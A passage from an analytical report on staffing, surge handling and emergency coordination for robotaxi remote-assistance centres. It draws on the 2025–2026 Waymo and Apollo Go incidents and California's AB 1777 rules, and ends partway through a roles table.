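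A small calculation shows the effect. Imagine a centre with so many operators that nothing ever waits, and count how many are busy. With an offered load of 25 and requests arriving singly, the count varies around 25 with a standard deviation of 5. If the same requests arrive in groups of *b*, and the groups are independent of one another, it becomes:

standard deviation = √(*a* × (*b* + 1) / 2)

For groups of ten, the standard deviation is about 11.7. The average load is 25 in both cases, so staffing to one standard deviation above the average takes 30 operators in the first case and about 37 in the second. A planner who looked only at the average would miss this difference.

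Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, study groups that the centre creates on purpose. In "look-ahead assistance", a car approaching an uncertain situation sends its current state to the centre. A computer simulates many ways the scene could develop and gives each version to a different person, who chooses or draws a path. The car receives all the answers before it arrives and uses the one that fits what has happened. One car can therefore briefly occupy dozens of people at once. Larger groups make the advice safer because they cover more possible scenes or let several people check the same one, but they also make the centre harder to staff.

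Daw and colleagues set staffing by the chance that the work exceeds the number of operators. The planner chooses a small acceptable chance and finds the fewest operators that meet it. Daw and colleagues prove that when work arrives in large groups, the amount of work in the centre behaves like water in a reservoir, jumping when a group arrives and then draining. It drains at a constant rate while all operators are busy, then more and more slowly as the remaining work shrinks and operators become free. This result holds even if arrivals are correlated or change with the time of day, but the explicit staffing formulas assume independent groups and a constant arrival rate.

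In one example they simulate, the groups vary widely in size and the centre has twice as many operators as there are tasks in an average group. If the average group had 100 tasks, the centre would have 200 operators, of whom 150 would be busy on average. Solving their equations for this case shows that all 200 would be busy about 54% of the time. If the same tasks arrived one by one, the Erlang C formula would put the chance of all 200 being busy below one in 10,000.

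They nevertheless conclude that remote centres would be substantially more efficient than safety drivers, even with the driving software of 2019. Safety drivers are easy to improve on, because each car needs one at all times. Companies mostly seem to use one agent per question rather than dozens, so the study is mainly useful to them for its treatment of grouped requests, whatever the cause of the grouping.

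A company can also keep requests from reaching the centre in groups. In Pony.ai's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), technology chief Tiancheng Lou described dispatch software that stops cars heading the same way from reaching a junction all at once. When one car meets a blocked road, the system also warns the rest of the fleet, which should turn many possible requests into one. Lou gave no figures, but the approach is sensible and takes little staff time. It mattered that month, when Pony.ai's cars were carrying crowds away from a series of concerts in Guangzhou.

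Zoox monitors how busy its staff are across its centres. If they are overstretched, it can transfer sessions, call in more people or reduce the load by making fewer taxis available. Taking idle cars out of service works well for a rush that builds over an hour, but it doesn't help with cars that are already stuck, for instance after a power cut has stopped hundreds of them.

### What a fixed ratio misses

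A government could set a minimum ratio of operators to vehicles, as China long did at about one to three, according to Human Progress. An inspector can enforce such a rule by counting people and cars, without access to confidential records. The law has to define which cars count, because this changes the ratio. Waymo has one operator for every 43 cars in its whole fleet, but about one for every 23 cars on the move.

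A fixed ratio doesn't account for how often the machines call for help or how long each call takes. At one operator to three cars, the example fleet of 1,500 active cars would need 500 operators, although only 25 would be busy on average. The company would still need 500 even if it improved its software so that the cars needed less help. The same ratio would provide too few operators for a poor prototype that needed a minute of help every two minutes, since three such cars would create enough work for one and a half people.

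Investors also watch the ratio of vehicles to operators. Longport, an investment platform, describes it in an article on Pony.ai as one of the keys to running driverless cars at scale. The ratio affects costs, but a company can improve it without improving the cars, by letting them wait longer for help or raising the threshold for requesting it.

A limit on waiting times would follow the need for staff more closely. A regulator might require, for example, that 99% of urgent requests reach a person within ten seconds, and leave the company to work out how many people that takes. To check this, the regulator would need to know when each request was made and when it was answered. It would also need to look for cars that should have called but didn't, because the missing requests would make the waiting times look better.

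## What happens when hundreds of machines need help at once?

A centre that answers nearly every request within seconds on an ordinary day can still be overwhelmed when a city's traffic lights go out. Waymo ran into this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and driverless taxis stood at dark junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

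### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The fullest account of the day is Waymo's (2026) filing of 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company's passenger service. It covers noon to 11 p.m., during which 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes the car also requests confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to cross, and waits for an answer. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution early in its driverless service, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a company post from three days after the power cut. The check had worked in smaller outages, when fewer cars needed an answer at once.

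Some traffic lights were dark by noon, but Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. The company's own buildings also lost power, so at about 3 p.m. it began calling cars back to the depot. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stayed at junctions, which made the traffic worse.

At 5.46 p.m. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 p.m., told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves. Lurie kept texting the locations of stuck cars for about three hours. Rides resumed the next day, except in the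 few areas still without power.

City officials say the trouble began earlier. The Voice of San Francisco quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, as saying problems with the fleet began "almost immediately". *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, a repost of local reporting, puts the first complaint to the city about a stalled Waymo at 2.30 p.m. One stalled car at 2.30 does not rule out a surge in requests at 5, and the complaint may not have reached Waymo. Still, nearly three and a half hours passed between that complaint and the suspension.

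### What the count of stops includes

Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports at least 63 manual retrievals, just under 4% of the stops, which is consistent with Waymo's figure.

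The authority also wrote in its summary that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, which cannot be right if only 829 were there. It appears to have counted each stop as a separate vehicle. The average was nearly two stops per car, though some may have had none and others several.

Waymo points out that the total includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic, and that the cars did not always need the help they received. But the 96% figure does not measure how long the cars stood still. A taxi that blocked a street for 40 minutes and then drove off would count as a success. The stops lasted at least two minutes each, which adds up to at least 53 hours, and the actual time may be much longer. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic.

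According to the transportation authority, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The true number may be higher, since San Francisco acknowledged in its filing to the commission that its records could not give a complete picture. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that dispatchers also struggled to reach the company, and that one spent 53 minutes on hold.

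### Why the centre fell behind

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that experts at first suspected the power cut had disabled the mobile network, so the cars could not reach the centre. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith offered two other explanations. The cars might have rejected the centre's advice, or the centre might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when it received more than it could handle. Waymo's own explanation is a backlog, which could have come from a poor system or from having too few people available.

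The average workload was probably manageable. Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If each crossing had taken a minute of an agent's time and the crossings had been spread evenly over the six hours from noon, about 20 agents would have been busy at any moment. Two months later, the company had about 70 on duty worldwide. So the requests probably came in a much shorter period, took longer than a minute each, or went to a group much smaller than 70.

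A peak in requests can quickly overwhelm a centre. The fleet from the previous section has 1,500 active cars, each making one request an hour, and 30 operators who take one minute per request. Suppose a power cut raises the rate to three requests an hour for each moving car. The centre then receives 75 requests a minute and answers 30, so at first the number of stopped cars grows by 45 a minute.

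It doesn't grow for ever, because a car that is waiting makes no new requests. Let *S* be the number of stopped cars, *N* the size of the active fleet, *r* the requests per moving car per minute, *c* the number of operators and *h* the handling time in minutes. Then, as long as all the operators are busy:

change in *S* per minute = *r*(*N* − *S*) − *c*/*h*

With the example's numbers, that is 0.05 × (1,500 − *S*) − 30, or 45 − 0.05*S*. If no cars are stopped at the start, the number after *t* minutes is:

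*S*(*t*) = 900 × (1 − e^(−*t*/20))

About 350 cars are stopped after ten minutes, 700 after half an hour and 855 after an hour. The number levels off near 900, because the 600 cars still moving then make 30 requests a minute, which is as many as the operators can answer. A typical car then drives for 20 minutes, waits half an hour for help and drives again.

If the lights come back after an hour and requests return to their normal rate, the centre needs another hour and a quarter to clear the backlog, because it has little spare capacity even on a normal day.

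These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not an estimate for Waymo. The equation does not include stopped cars blocking other cars, which would make things worse. It also leaves out cars that resolve their own requests, as Waymo's often do, which would make things better.

Koopman told Fortune that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. The calculation supports suspending service early, since most of the harm in the example happens in the first half-hour. His view that the software did not fail is harder to accept in full, because its requests for confirmation at dark signals created the work that the centre could not do.

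Missy Cummings, whose fan-out formula includes the time machines spend waiting, thought Waymo should have seen the problem coming. "This is not an edge case," she told Axios. "California loses power all the time." Cummings is a former safety adviser to the federal road safety regulator and now runs a robotics centre at George Mason University. Her criticism is fair when applied to the dark traffic lights. Waymo had planned for those, but it had not adjusted the confirmation check for a fleet of its current size.

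### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The San Francisco centre responded too slowly, but in the Chinese city of Wuhan, driverless cars run by the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service may have lost contact with their centre. Police began receiving reports at 8.57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

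Officials have released few findings. Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure, reported no injuries and said the investigation was continuing. According to the news site GDN Online, the widely repeated figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video. Press reports say that other drivers hit some of the stopped cars from behind and that the longest wait inside a car was nearly two hours. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes police and company staff going from car to car until the early hours to get passengers out.

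Some passengers reached help much faster than others. One saw a message on the car's screen promising staff within five minutes, waited ten, and pressed the emergency button. Someone answered in a little over ten seconds, blamed a network fault and let the passenger leave, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another told reporters that the system cut off every call from the button and that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Others called the police. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but this was little help on an elevated road with traffic passing on both sides.

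Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems was a more likely cause of the Wuhan outage than a fault in the driving software. Wang (2026) reports this view in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, which also describes how a passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stuck on a ring road. About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, an automated voice blamed a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded, which suggests the car had been physically able to drive.

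By July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) was presenting the lost connection as fact, without giving a source. It may well be right, but what a call handler or a recorded voice tells a stranded passenger does not establish the cause. The city's transport bureau had promised to publish the results of its investigation. As of September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its fixes, according to FintecDaily.

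If Zhu is right, hiring more operators would not have prevented the stoppage. The cars needed to be able to pull over without an operator's advice, and the passengers needed a voice link that did not depend on the failed system.

The government responded publicly on 14 April, when three ministries told local authorities to inspect their driverless-vehicle trials and improve their emergency response. The notice mentions only "recent safety events" (*China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles*, People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026), but *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (Wang and Woo, Reuters, 2026) connected it to Wuhan.

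Reports of the better-known measure, a halt to new permits, rely on unnamed sources. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report from late April, says that companies could not add driverless taxis, start new trials or enter new cities. Existing services elsewhere continued, while Baidu's in Wuhan stayed shut. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), also citing unnamed sources, says that some cities were issuing permits again by late July, after a review that ended in June. In August passengers could again order Baidu's cars in three Wuhan districts, all away from the busiest central streets.

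### San Francisco again, 4 July 2026

Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again half a year after the power cut. More than 100,000 people came to the city for the Independence Day fireworks, and dozens of the cars were caught in traffic leaving the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of charge and needed towing. Many people in the area also lost mobile phone service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Koopman told the station that a car without a connection can't get help, and that even with connections, a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once.

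Nobody has published an official finding on how much of this was Waymo's fault. The company blamed extreme congestion. Uber, a competitor, wrote a letter blaming obstructions by Waymo's cars, but *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) notes that more people came than expected, many of them by car. The mayor asked the state for new standards, including proof that companies can cope with large incidents. The mayor's letter also cited reports that the manual override for emergency crews had not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

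The July failure was different from the one in December. An agent at a centre can confirm that a dark junction is safe to cross, but cannot make space in a traffic jam or recharge a battery. Waymo's changes after the power cut were mostly about dark traffic lights, so they could have done little to help in July.

### Noticing early and answering once

A centre can handle a surge by answering more requests, reducing the number it receives or having fewer cars on the road. The table applies several such changes to the example, each made before the surge begins. The figures exclude cars the company has deliberately parked.

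| Change | Stopped after 10 minutes | Eventual number stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 900 |
| Ten more operators | 280 | 700 |
| Answers take 30 seconds instead of 60 | 120 | 300 |
| Each moving car makes half as many requests | 70 | 300 |
| Half the fleet is already parked | 60 | 150 |

All of this depends on an early warning. The example centre normally gets 25 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 5 if they arrive independently. An alarm set at 45 requests a minute would almost certainly go off in the first minute of a threefold surge, but it would also go off by chance about twice a week. Real requests come in groups, so false alarms would be more frequent.

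Counting one type of request works better. Questions about dark traffic lights are rare on a normal day, so even a small cluster is a warning sign. By the end of January, Waymo had installed an alert for sudden increases in these requests. That alert would not have caught the July jam. To detect a jam like that, a centre needs a more general measure, such as the number of cars in one district that have been stationary for several minutes. Outside information could give even earlier warning. On 20 December, for example, traffic lights were already dark five hours before the surge.

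An alarm is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on it. Waymo has incident managers on duty at all hours, but on the day of the power cut, about 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. In the example, that is long enough for the number of stopped cars to nearly reach its maximum.

Waymo can now also mark a whole region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context, so they request fewer confirmations. This is probably the most valuable of its changes, because staff don't have to confirm the same blackout separately at hundreds of junctions.

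But a shared answer also spreads any mistake to every car that uses it. The agent who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin released one car, but a similar mistake about a whole district could release hundreds. Some junctions will also be exceptions, such as those where police directed traffic by hand during the power cut. A car that treated those as four-way stops would have been ignoring an officer. Power also returns to different streets at different times. The answer should therefore expire after a short period unless someone renews it, and what a car detects at its own junction should take priority.

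### Deciding which car comes first

Triage means answering requests in order of urgency instead of order of arrival. It can nearly eliminate the wait for urgent requests, though operators don't answer any more requests overall. In the example, 30 operators who each take a minute per request finish one every two seconds on average. If a tenth of the 75 requests a minute are urgent and always go to the next free operator, those requests wait less than three seconds on average, even with hundreds of other cars in the queue.

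Urgent requests are hard to identify. The centre can use a map to rank a car on tram tracks or outside a fire station, but a car may not detect that an ambulance two streets away needs to get past. The centre therefore has to combine the cars' requests with reports from passengers and the city. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had created a triage-type system, though the city's summary gives no details of how it ranks cars.

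Smith also noticed that some driverless taxis in the pictures from San Francisco were blocking others. If car A is stuck behind car B, helping A first achieves nothing. The software therefore needs to arrange requests in the order in which the cars can be freed, rather than treat them as unrelated. It should also drop requests that cars have already settled, so that agents don't waste time opening them while other cars wait. Smith thinks handling the queue poorly can cause much longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would.

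A long queue is also far less dangerous if cars can pull to the kerb before requesting help. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as Level 3 automation, below the Level 4 usually claimed for driverless taxis.

### Reserve staff and a second site

Each additional operator reduces the eventual number of stopped cars in the example by only 20. Answering requests as fast as they come in would take 45 more operators, and keeping waits short would take a few more than that. Each post needs about five employees, so keeping 45 spare operators on duty at all hours would take about 225 people, most of whom would have nothing to do for nearly the whole year.

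A cheaper reserve is staff who normally do other work, such as trainers, but stay certified to handle simple requests. They have to arrive quickly, because if 50 of them log in half an hour after the surge begins, about 700 cars have already stopped, and clearing the queue takes roughly another half-hour. Borrowing staff from a pool that serves several cities is faster if the other cities are quiet, but an earthquake or a storm may affect several of them at once.

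Field crews run short too. If a crew takes 45 minutes to reach and move each car, ten crews need nearly five hours for 63 cars. In December, police and firefighters moved at least two cars. The city and Waymo agreed at the hearing that companies rely too much on first responders to move cars, but Waymo would not say when it would have more capacity.

A second centre protects against the loss of the first. It would have made little difference on 20 December, since the agents were not in San Francisco and the problem was too many requests. It also works only if it is large enough. Suppose the 30 operators sit in two centres of 15 and one centre loses power on a normal day. The other can answer only 15 of the 25 requests that arrive each minute, so nearly 380 cars are stopped after an hour. To avoid that, the company must be able to call in more people quickly at the remaining centre, or cut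 the active fleet to the 900 cars that 15 operators can support.

The two sites also need separate power supplies and network routes, and separate computer systems where possible. If the Wuhan failure did begin in Baidu's central systems, operators at a second site connected to those systems could not have helped either. Companies rarely find every shared component by studying a diagram, so disconnecting one site on purpose, at a quiet hour with few cars out, is a more convincing test.

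### Parking early and needing less help

Parking cars early has the largest effect in the table, and it reduces service less than it seems to. At the higher request rate, 30 operators can keep only 600 cars moving. The other 900 will be stopped during the emergency anyway, and the company can only choose whether they stop in parking bays or in the middle of junctions. A sensible plan would park slightly more than 900, to leave the operators some spare capacity.

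Before parking, cars have to finish their trips or let passengers out somewhere safe, and they may have to cross more junctions with unlit traffic lights to reach a parking place. The depots may also be out of action, as some of Waymo's were. A company therefore needs to know in advance where several hundred cars can wait on ordinary streets without using the charge they need to return to a depot.

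Stopping the whole service at the first sign of trouble would also harm people who depend on it. Smith told ABC7 that a hospital technician still has to get to work during a major event. Withdrawing the empty cars first avoids some of this harm because it strands nobody.

The lasting remedy is to build machines that need fewer confirmations. Halving the requests in the example cuts the number of stopped cars by two-thirds without extra staff, and it takes effect immediately. Waymo says it is refining its confirmation rules to match its present scale. A draft Chinese national standard finished in June 2026 would require a driverless system to choose a reasonable response by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网科技.

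Engineers risk removing necessary requests along with needless ones. Waymo can check for this because it knows how its agents answered thousands of questions about dark junctions. If agents nearly always confirmed the car's plan, the question was probably unnecessary. Engineers should use the cases in which agents rejected the plan to decide which questions to keep.

Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. A company can also rehearse at the centre by replaying a day's recorded requests at three times their normal rate and timing how long staff take to notice the surge, start parking cars and clear the queue. To make the exercise harder, it can start with half the staff unable to log in.

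## How should the centre work with passengers and emergency services?

A centre also has to work with police, fire and ambulance crews when a single car is in trouble, which happens far more often than a citywide power cut. Suppose another driver runs a red light late at night and hits the side of a driverless taxi, injuring the passenger's leg. With no employee in the car, the centre has to do most of what a taxi driver would do. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) and Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) explain the companies' procedures to emergency crews. Both predate California's latest emergency rules, so the companies may have changed some details.

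### A crash with an injured passenger

The car normally detects the collision itself. According to Waymo's guide, it then brakes to a full stop and immediately notifies the centre. But Waymo's advice for riders, *What to do after a collision*, warns that a car may drive on to a safer spot, depending partly on how severe the crash was. The operator should therefore first check on the video whether the car has stopped and whether anyone is in front of it or underneath.

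Next, the operator makes sure the car stays still. A Waymo car cannot drive itself after an airbag has gone off, or while a door is open, the car is in Park or the parking brake is on. A violent crash will often immobilise the car, but after a lighter one it may still be able to drive. *Order to Adopt*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for test vehicles, requires remote assistants to be able to stop a car in its current path and keep it there.

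The operator can then speak to the passenger through the car's speakers. When a car cannot continue, Waymo tells riders to stay seated with seatbelts fastened, though they may leave if they think it best. Staying is sensible for someone with an injured leg in the middle of a road, but not if there is smoke. The operator should find out whether the passenger is alert, where they are hurt and whether they can get out, because an emergency dispatcher will probably ask the same questions.

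Waymo's staff call 911 if necessary, for example if someone is hurt. The passenger may also call, but the centre shouldn't rely on this, since an injured person may not know which street they are on. A 911 call normally goes to dispatchers near the caller, so an operator in Michigan needs another way to reach the dispatchers in each city the fleet serves. The operator can give dispatchers the car's position, direction of travel, lane and number plate.

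Dispatchers also need to know about hazards, especially the battery. A battery fire can take up to 24 hours to put out, according to Waymo's guide, and as much as 40,000 gallons (about 150,000 litres) of water, according to Zoox's. Zoox's remote operators can see live diagnostics from the battery, so they may be able to warn a crew before it arrives.

The crew then has to reach the passenger and make the car safe. The steps differ a good deal between the two vehicles.

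| Task | Waymo's Jaguar | Zoox's robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Contact the centre | Hotline, or a button on the steering wheel | Hotline, or an audio link on the doors |
| Open the doors | Ask staff to unlock them, or break a window | Press the door button, ask staff, or break the glass and pull a release handle |
| Stop it driving itself | Open a door and keep it open | Ask staff to switch off self-driving |
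| Move it | Ask staff to authorise manual mode, then drive | Tow it if it cannot move under its own power, since it has no steering wheel |

Some of these steps are urgent. After a crash, Zoox's powered doors work for only about five minutes before a battery drains. Waymo advises crews to wait for remote unlocking only if there is time and no sign of smoke, fire or battery heating.

Few firefighters will remember all this for every model. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, asks for one standard procedure because crews with a four-minute response won't stop to look up a vehicle (Bloomberg, *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, Transport Topics, July 2026). A federal bill announced in July 2026 would have the national regulator develop emergency standards. Waymo supports standardisation (KQED, *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*, 2026). Until there is a standard,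 the operator should tell the dispatcher how to open that particular car while the crew is on its way.

When the crew arrives, the operator should report any change in the passenger's condition and confirm that the car will not move. At Waymo, remote assistance agents pass such cases to the Event Response Team, and a roadside worker may join later to remove the car. Information can get lost at each transfer, so one person should stay on the line from the first call to 911 until the crew takes charge of the passenger.

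### What California requires

California law requires parts of this procedure. The governor signed AB 1777 on 27 September 2024 (Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting, *Public Safety To Improve When Autonomous Vehicles Operate On CA Streets*, 2024). Its emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 and cover vehicles with no human operator on board, whether the company has a testing or a deployment permit (AGORA, *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)*, 2024, an unofficial copy of the text).

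A company must run a free telephone line for emergency officials, including dispatchers, whenever it has a vehicle on a public road. A remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds. Each vehicle also needs a two-way voice link that lets a nearby official reach an operator within 30 seconds. Heavy commercial trucks are exempt from the voice link but not from the telephone line.

The operator must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The word "or" in this requirement leaves some doubt about whether a company has to offer all three. A centre should offer every option the vehicle allows, because immobilising a car that is blocking an ambulance doesn't clear the way.

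If a vehicle has an override system that lets someone on the spot move it, the company must give police and firefighters access in an emergency and train them to use it. The law doesn't require a company to add such a system to a vehicle like Zoox's. Reports of override trouble on 4 July, three days after the duty began, suggest that access doesn't guarantee that the system works.

The DMV adopted its matching rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The wording for test vehicles is looser than the statute in two places, one of which concerns the person who answers the telephone. The statute requires that person to have situational awareness of "all autonomous vehicles on public roads", which is hardly possible with a fleet of thousands, while the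 rules require awareness only of "the autonomous vehicle".

The statute also gives the operator who answers the power to immobilise the car. The rules only require the company to have remote staff with that power, and they count customer support as remote staff. But the statute still applies, so having a call handler answer in 30 seconds and then look for a colleague who can act would not meet the statute, even though the rules might seem to allow this. A quick answer is also of little use to a crew left waiting for a transfer.

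The 30-second limit would have made a large difference during the December 2025 power cut. San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The calls averaged about five minutes, most of it on hold. Waymo later blamed the slow answers on a surge in requests from its cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026). That explanation suggests that the same staff handled both the hotline and the cars' requests.

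A separate hotline team need not be large. The 31 calls came over roughly five hours, so even if all the time on the line had been spent in conversation, they would have kept one operator busy only about half the time. With three people reserved for the line, about 1% of calls would have waited more than 30 seconds, according to the Erlang C formula. Emergency calls come in bursts and from more than one agency, so a real centre would need some reserve staff. But filling three posts around the clock takes only about 15 employees, which a large company can easily afford.

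### Clearing an area

Emergency officials in California can also send a company an "emergency geofencing message" to keep its vehicles out of an area. The official may describe the area by address, junction or coordinates and must say how long the restriction will last. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, and the statute sets no deadline for the cars to leave. The California DMV changed its draft definition after commenters objected that it went beyond the statute, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). A car travelling at 15 mph covers half a mile in two minutes, so it could drive into a fire scene before its instructions arrive. Officials may therefore need to mark an area larger than the scene, and companies should aim to respond much faster than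 the law requires.

An instruction also doesn't help when a car cannot move. On the night of the power cut, before the new duty existed, the city sent messages about the Grant Avenue fire at 5.32 and 5.37 p.m., but a Waymo car still blocked a fire engine. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5.43, and at 5.53 a dispatcher was still on hold. Under the present rules, somebody would have had to answer before 5.44. After an instruction goes out, the centre therefore has to check which cars are still in the area and deal with each of them.

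### Sleeping passengers and medical emergencies

California's 30-second limits protect emergency officials but not passengers. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes a frightened passenger who pressed the support button on a highway and got no answer until the car had left the highway by itself. A passenger who has collapsed can't press a button, so staff need another way to notice the problem.

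An unresponsive passenger is usually just asleep. Emergency services in Austin recorded 99 calls about "sleepers" in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Transport Topics. If a passenger doesn't answer a remote assistant through the speakers, company rules often require the assistant to call 911. If the assistant cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack. About 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital.

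Assuming each call occupies one crew for half an hour, the 96 or so calls that did not lead to hospital took about 48 crew-hours, or 16 for each passenger who did go. The city bears that burden rather than the company, and the crews may be needed elsewhere. But a person whose heart has stopped can die within minutes, so a company can't solve the problem simply by telling staff to call less often.

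Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute ride in Los Angeles and woke when firefighters opened the door, nearly an hour after the trip had ended. The remote assistant had tried repeatedly to wake him before calling 911. The call turned out to be unnecessary, but if Kasendar had been seriously ill, help would have come far too late. The Bloomberg report mentions no case in which staff mistook an emergency for sleep, but the companies publish no figures, so outsiders cannot know how often it happens.

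Better information would reduce both kinds of mistake. Without a view of the cabin, staff would have to treat every sleeping passenger who doesn't respond as a possible heart attack. When a trip ends and nobody gets out, staff should speak to the passenger within a minute or two and use the cabin camera to check for breathing. If they can't see any, they should call 911 immediately. If the passenger is breathing but doesn't wake, the cause could still be an overdose or a stroke, so staff should describe what they see to a dispatcher and let the dispatcher decide what to send.

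Cabin monitoring can also detect an emergency before anybody calls. In December 2025 a Waymo car in San Francisco detected "unusual activity". A remote assistant checked on the passenger, found that she was giving birth and contacted 911.

### Who should move a stranded car?

San Francisco's emergency services say that removing driverless cars is not their job. At the March 2026 hearing on the power cut, Waymo's Sam Cooper said the company had helped train 1,000 of the city's first responders online. City supervisor Alan Wong replied that "our first responders should not be AAA roadside assistance", referring to the American motoring association, according to Futurism. An industry representative had also told an earlier meeting that moving a car was "never the responsibility" of a first responder, only an additional option, Mission Local reported.

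In practice, crews often have little choice but to move a car themselves. According to SFMTA, San Francisco firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external audio system. If the company's staff cannot move the car remotely, they may release it for a firefighter to drive. The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars during the power cut, and thinks there were more. Waymo knew of two. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a car before more units could get in.

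Waiting for a company crew can be worse. At 5.28 p.m. that day, city staff asked Waymo to move the car holding up an ambulance. At 5.55 they were still asking when Waymo's field team would arrive.

The companies do not publish how many recovery crews they have or how long these take to arrive, but a rough calculation shows what a fast service would need. If crews are spread evenly over a city, the average travel time to the nearest one is approximately:

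travel time = 0.65 × √(area / number of crews) / speed

The factor of 0.65 allows for street routes being longer than straight lines. San Francisco covers about 47 square miles. The table assumes an average speed of 12 mph, two people per crew (one to drive the stranded car and one to bring back the crew's own vehicle) and five employees per post.

| Free crews on duty | Average travel time | Employees needed |
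|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 minutes | 10 |
| 4 | 11 minutes | 40 |
| 16 | 6 minutes | 160 |
| 31 | 4 minutes | 310 |

Halving the travel time takes four times as many crews. Four crews seem reasonable for a car that is only blocking a lane, but even with 31, a crew would take as long on average as the first fire engine took to reach the Grant Avenue fire. Crews would also get caught in traffic. Dozens of cars still got stuck on 4 July 2026, although Waymo had a team ready to take manual control of stuck cars and an employee in the city's emergency operations centre.

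Firefighters therefore need a way to move a car themselves when a life is at risk, however many crews the company can afford. In other cases the company should move the car, remotely if it can and with its own crew if it can't. Bryant Walker Smith told Bloomberg that a company loses much of its incentive to act when somebody else takes on the responsibility. A city could restore some of that incentive by charging the company whenever a public crew has to move one of its cars.

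## How should roles, shifts and training be organised?

Moving one stranded taxi can involve a remote assistant, an emergency specialist, someone talking to the passenger and a field crew. The company has to decide in advance what each of them may do, because a fire crew cannot wait while they work it out.

### Who may decide what

Waymo has disclosed more about its structure than its competitors have. General remote assistance agents handle routine requests, from checking that a cabin is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. The company's most experienced assistants form the Event Response Team, which handles collisions. Separate Rider Support staff contact passengers when the software detects an interrupted trip. According to Waymo's filing about the power cut, the incident managers who coordinate the response to a crisis can call on more than 100 specialists and have a combined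 100-plus years of experience in public safety. The combined experience is hard to interpret without knowing how many managers there are.

At Tesla, by contrast, an operator who cannot free a car by giving it advice moves on to stronger tools, and may finally drive the car, instead of passing it to a more senior team. In its letter to Markey, Tesla mentions team leads who audit cases, but not a separate emergency team or a requirement that a lead approve remote driving. The operator doesn't have to explain the scene to a colleague, but may decide alone whether to drive the car after failing several times to free it. Getting a second person's approval would take a few seconds, usually an acceptable delay when a car is stopped, and might have prevented the collision with the tree stump in Houston.

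Neither company has published who may suspend the service. The table is therefore a proposal, using roles much like Waymo's.

| Role | May decide alone | Passes the case on when |
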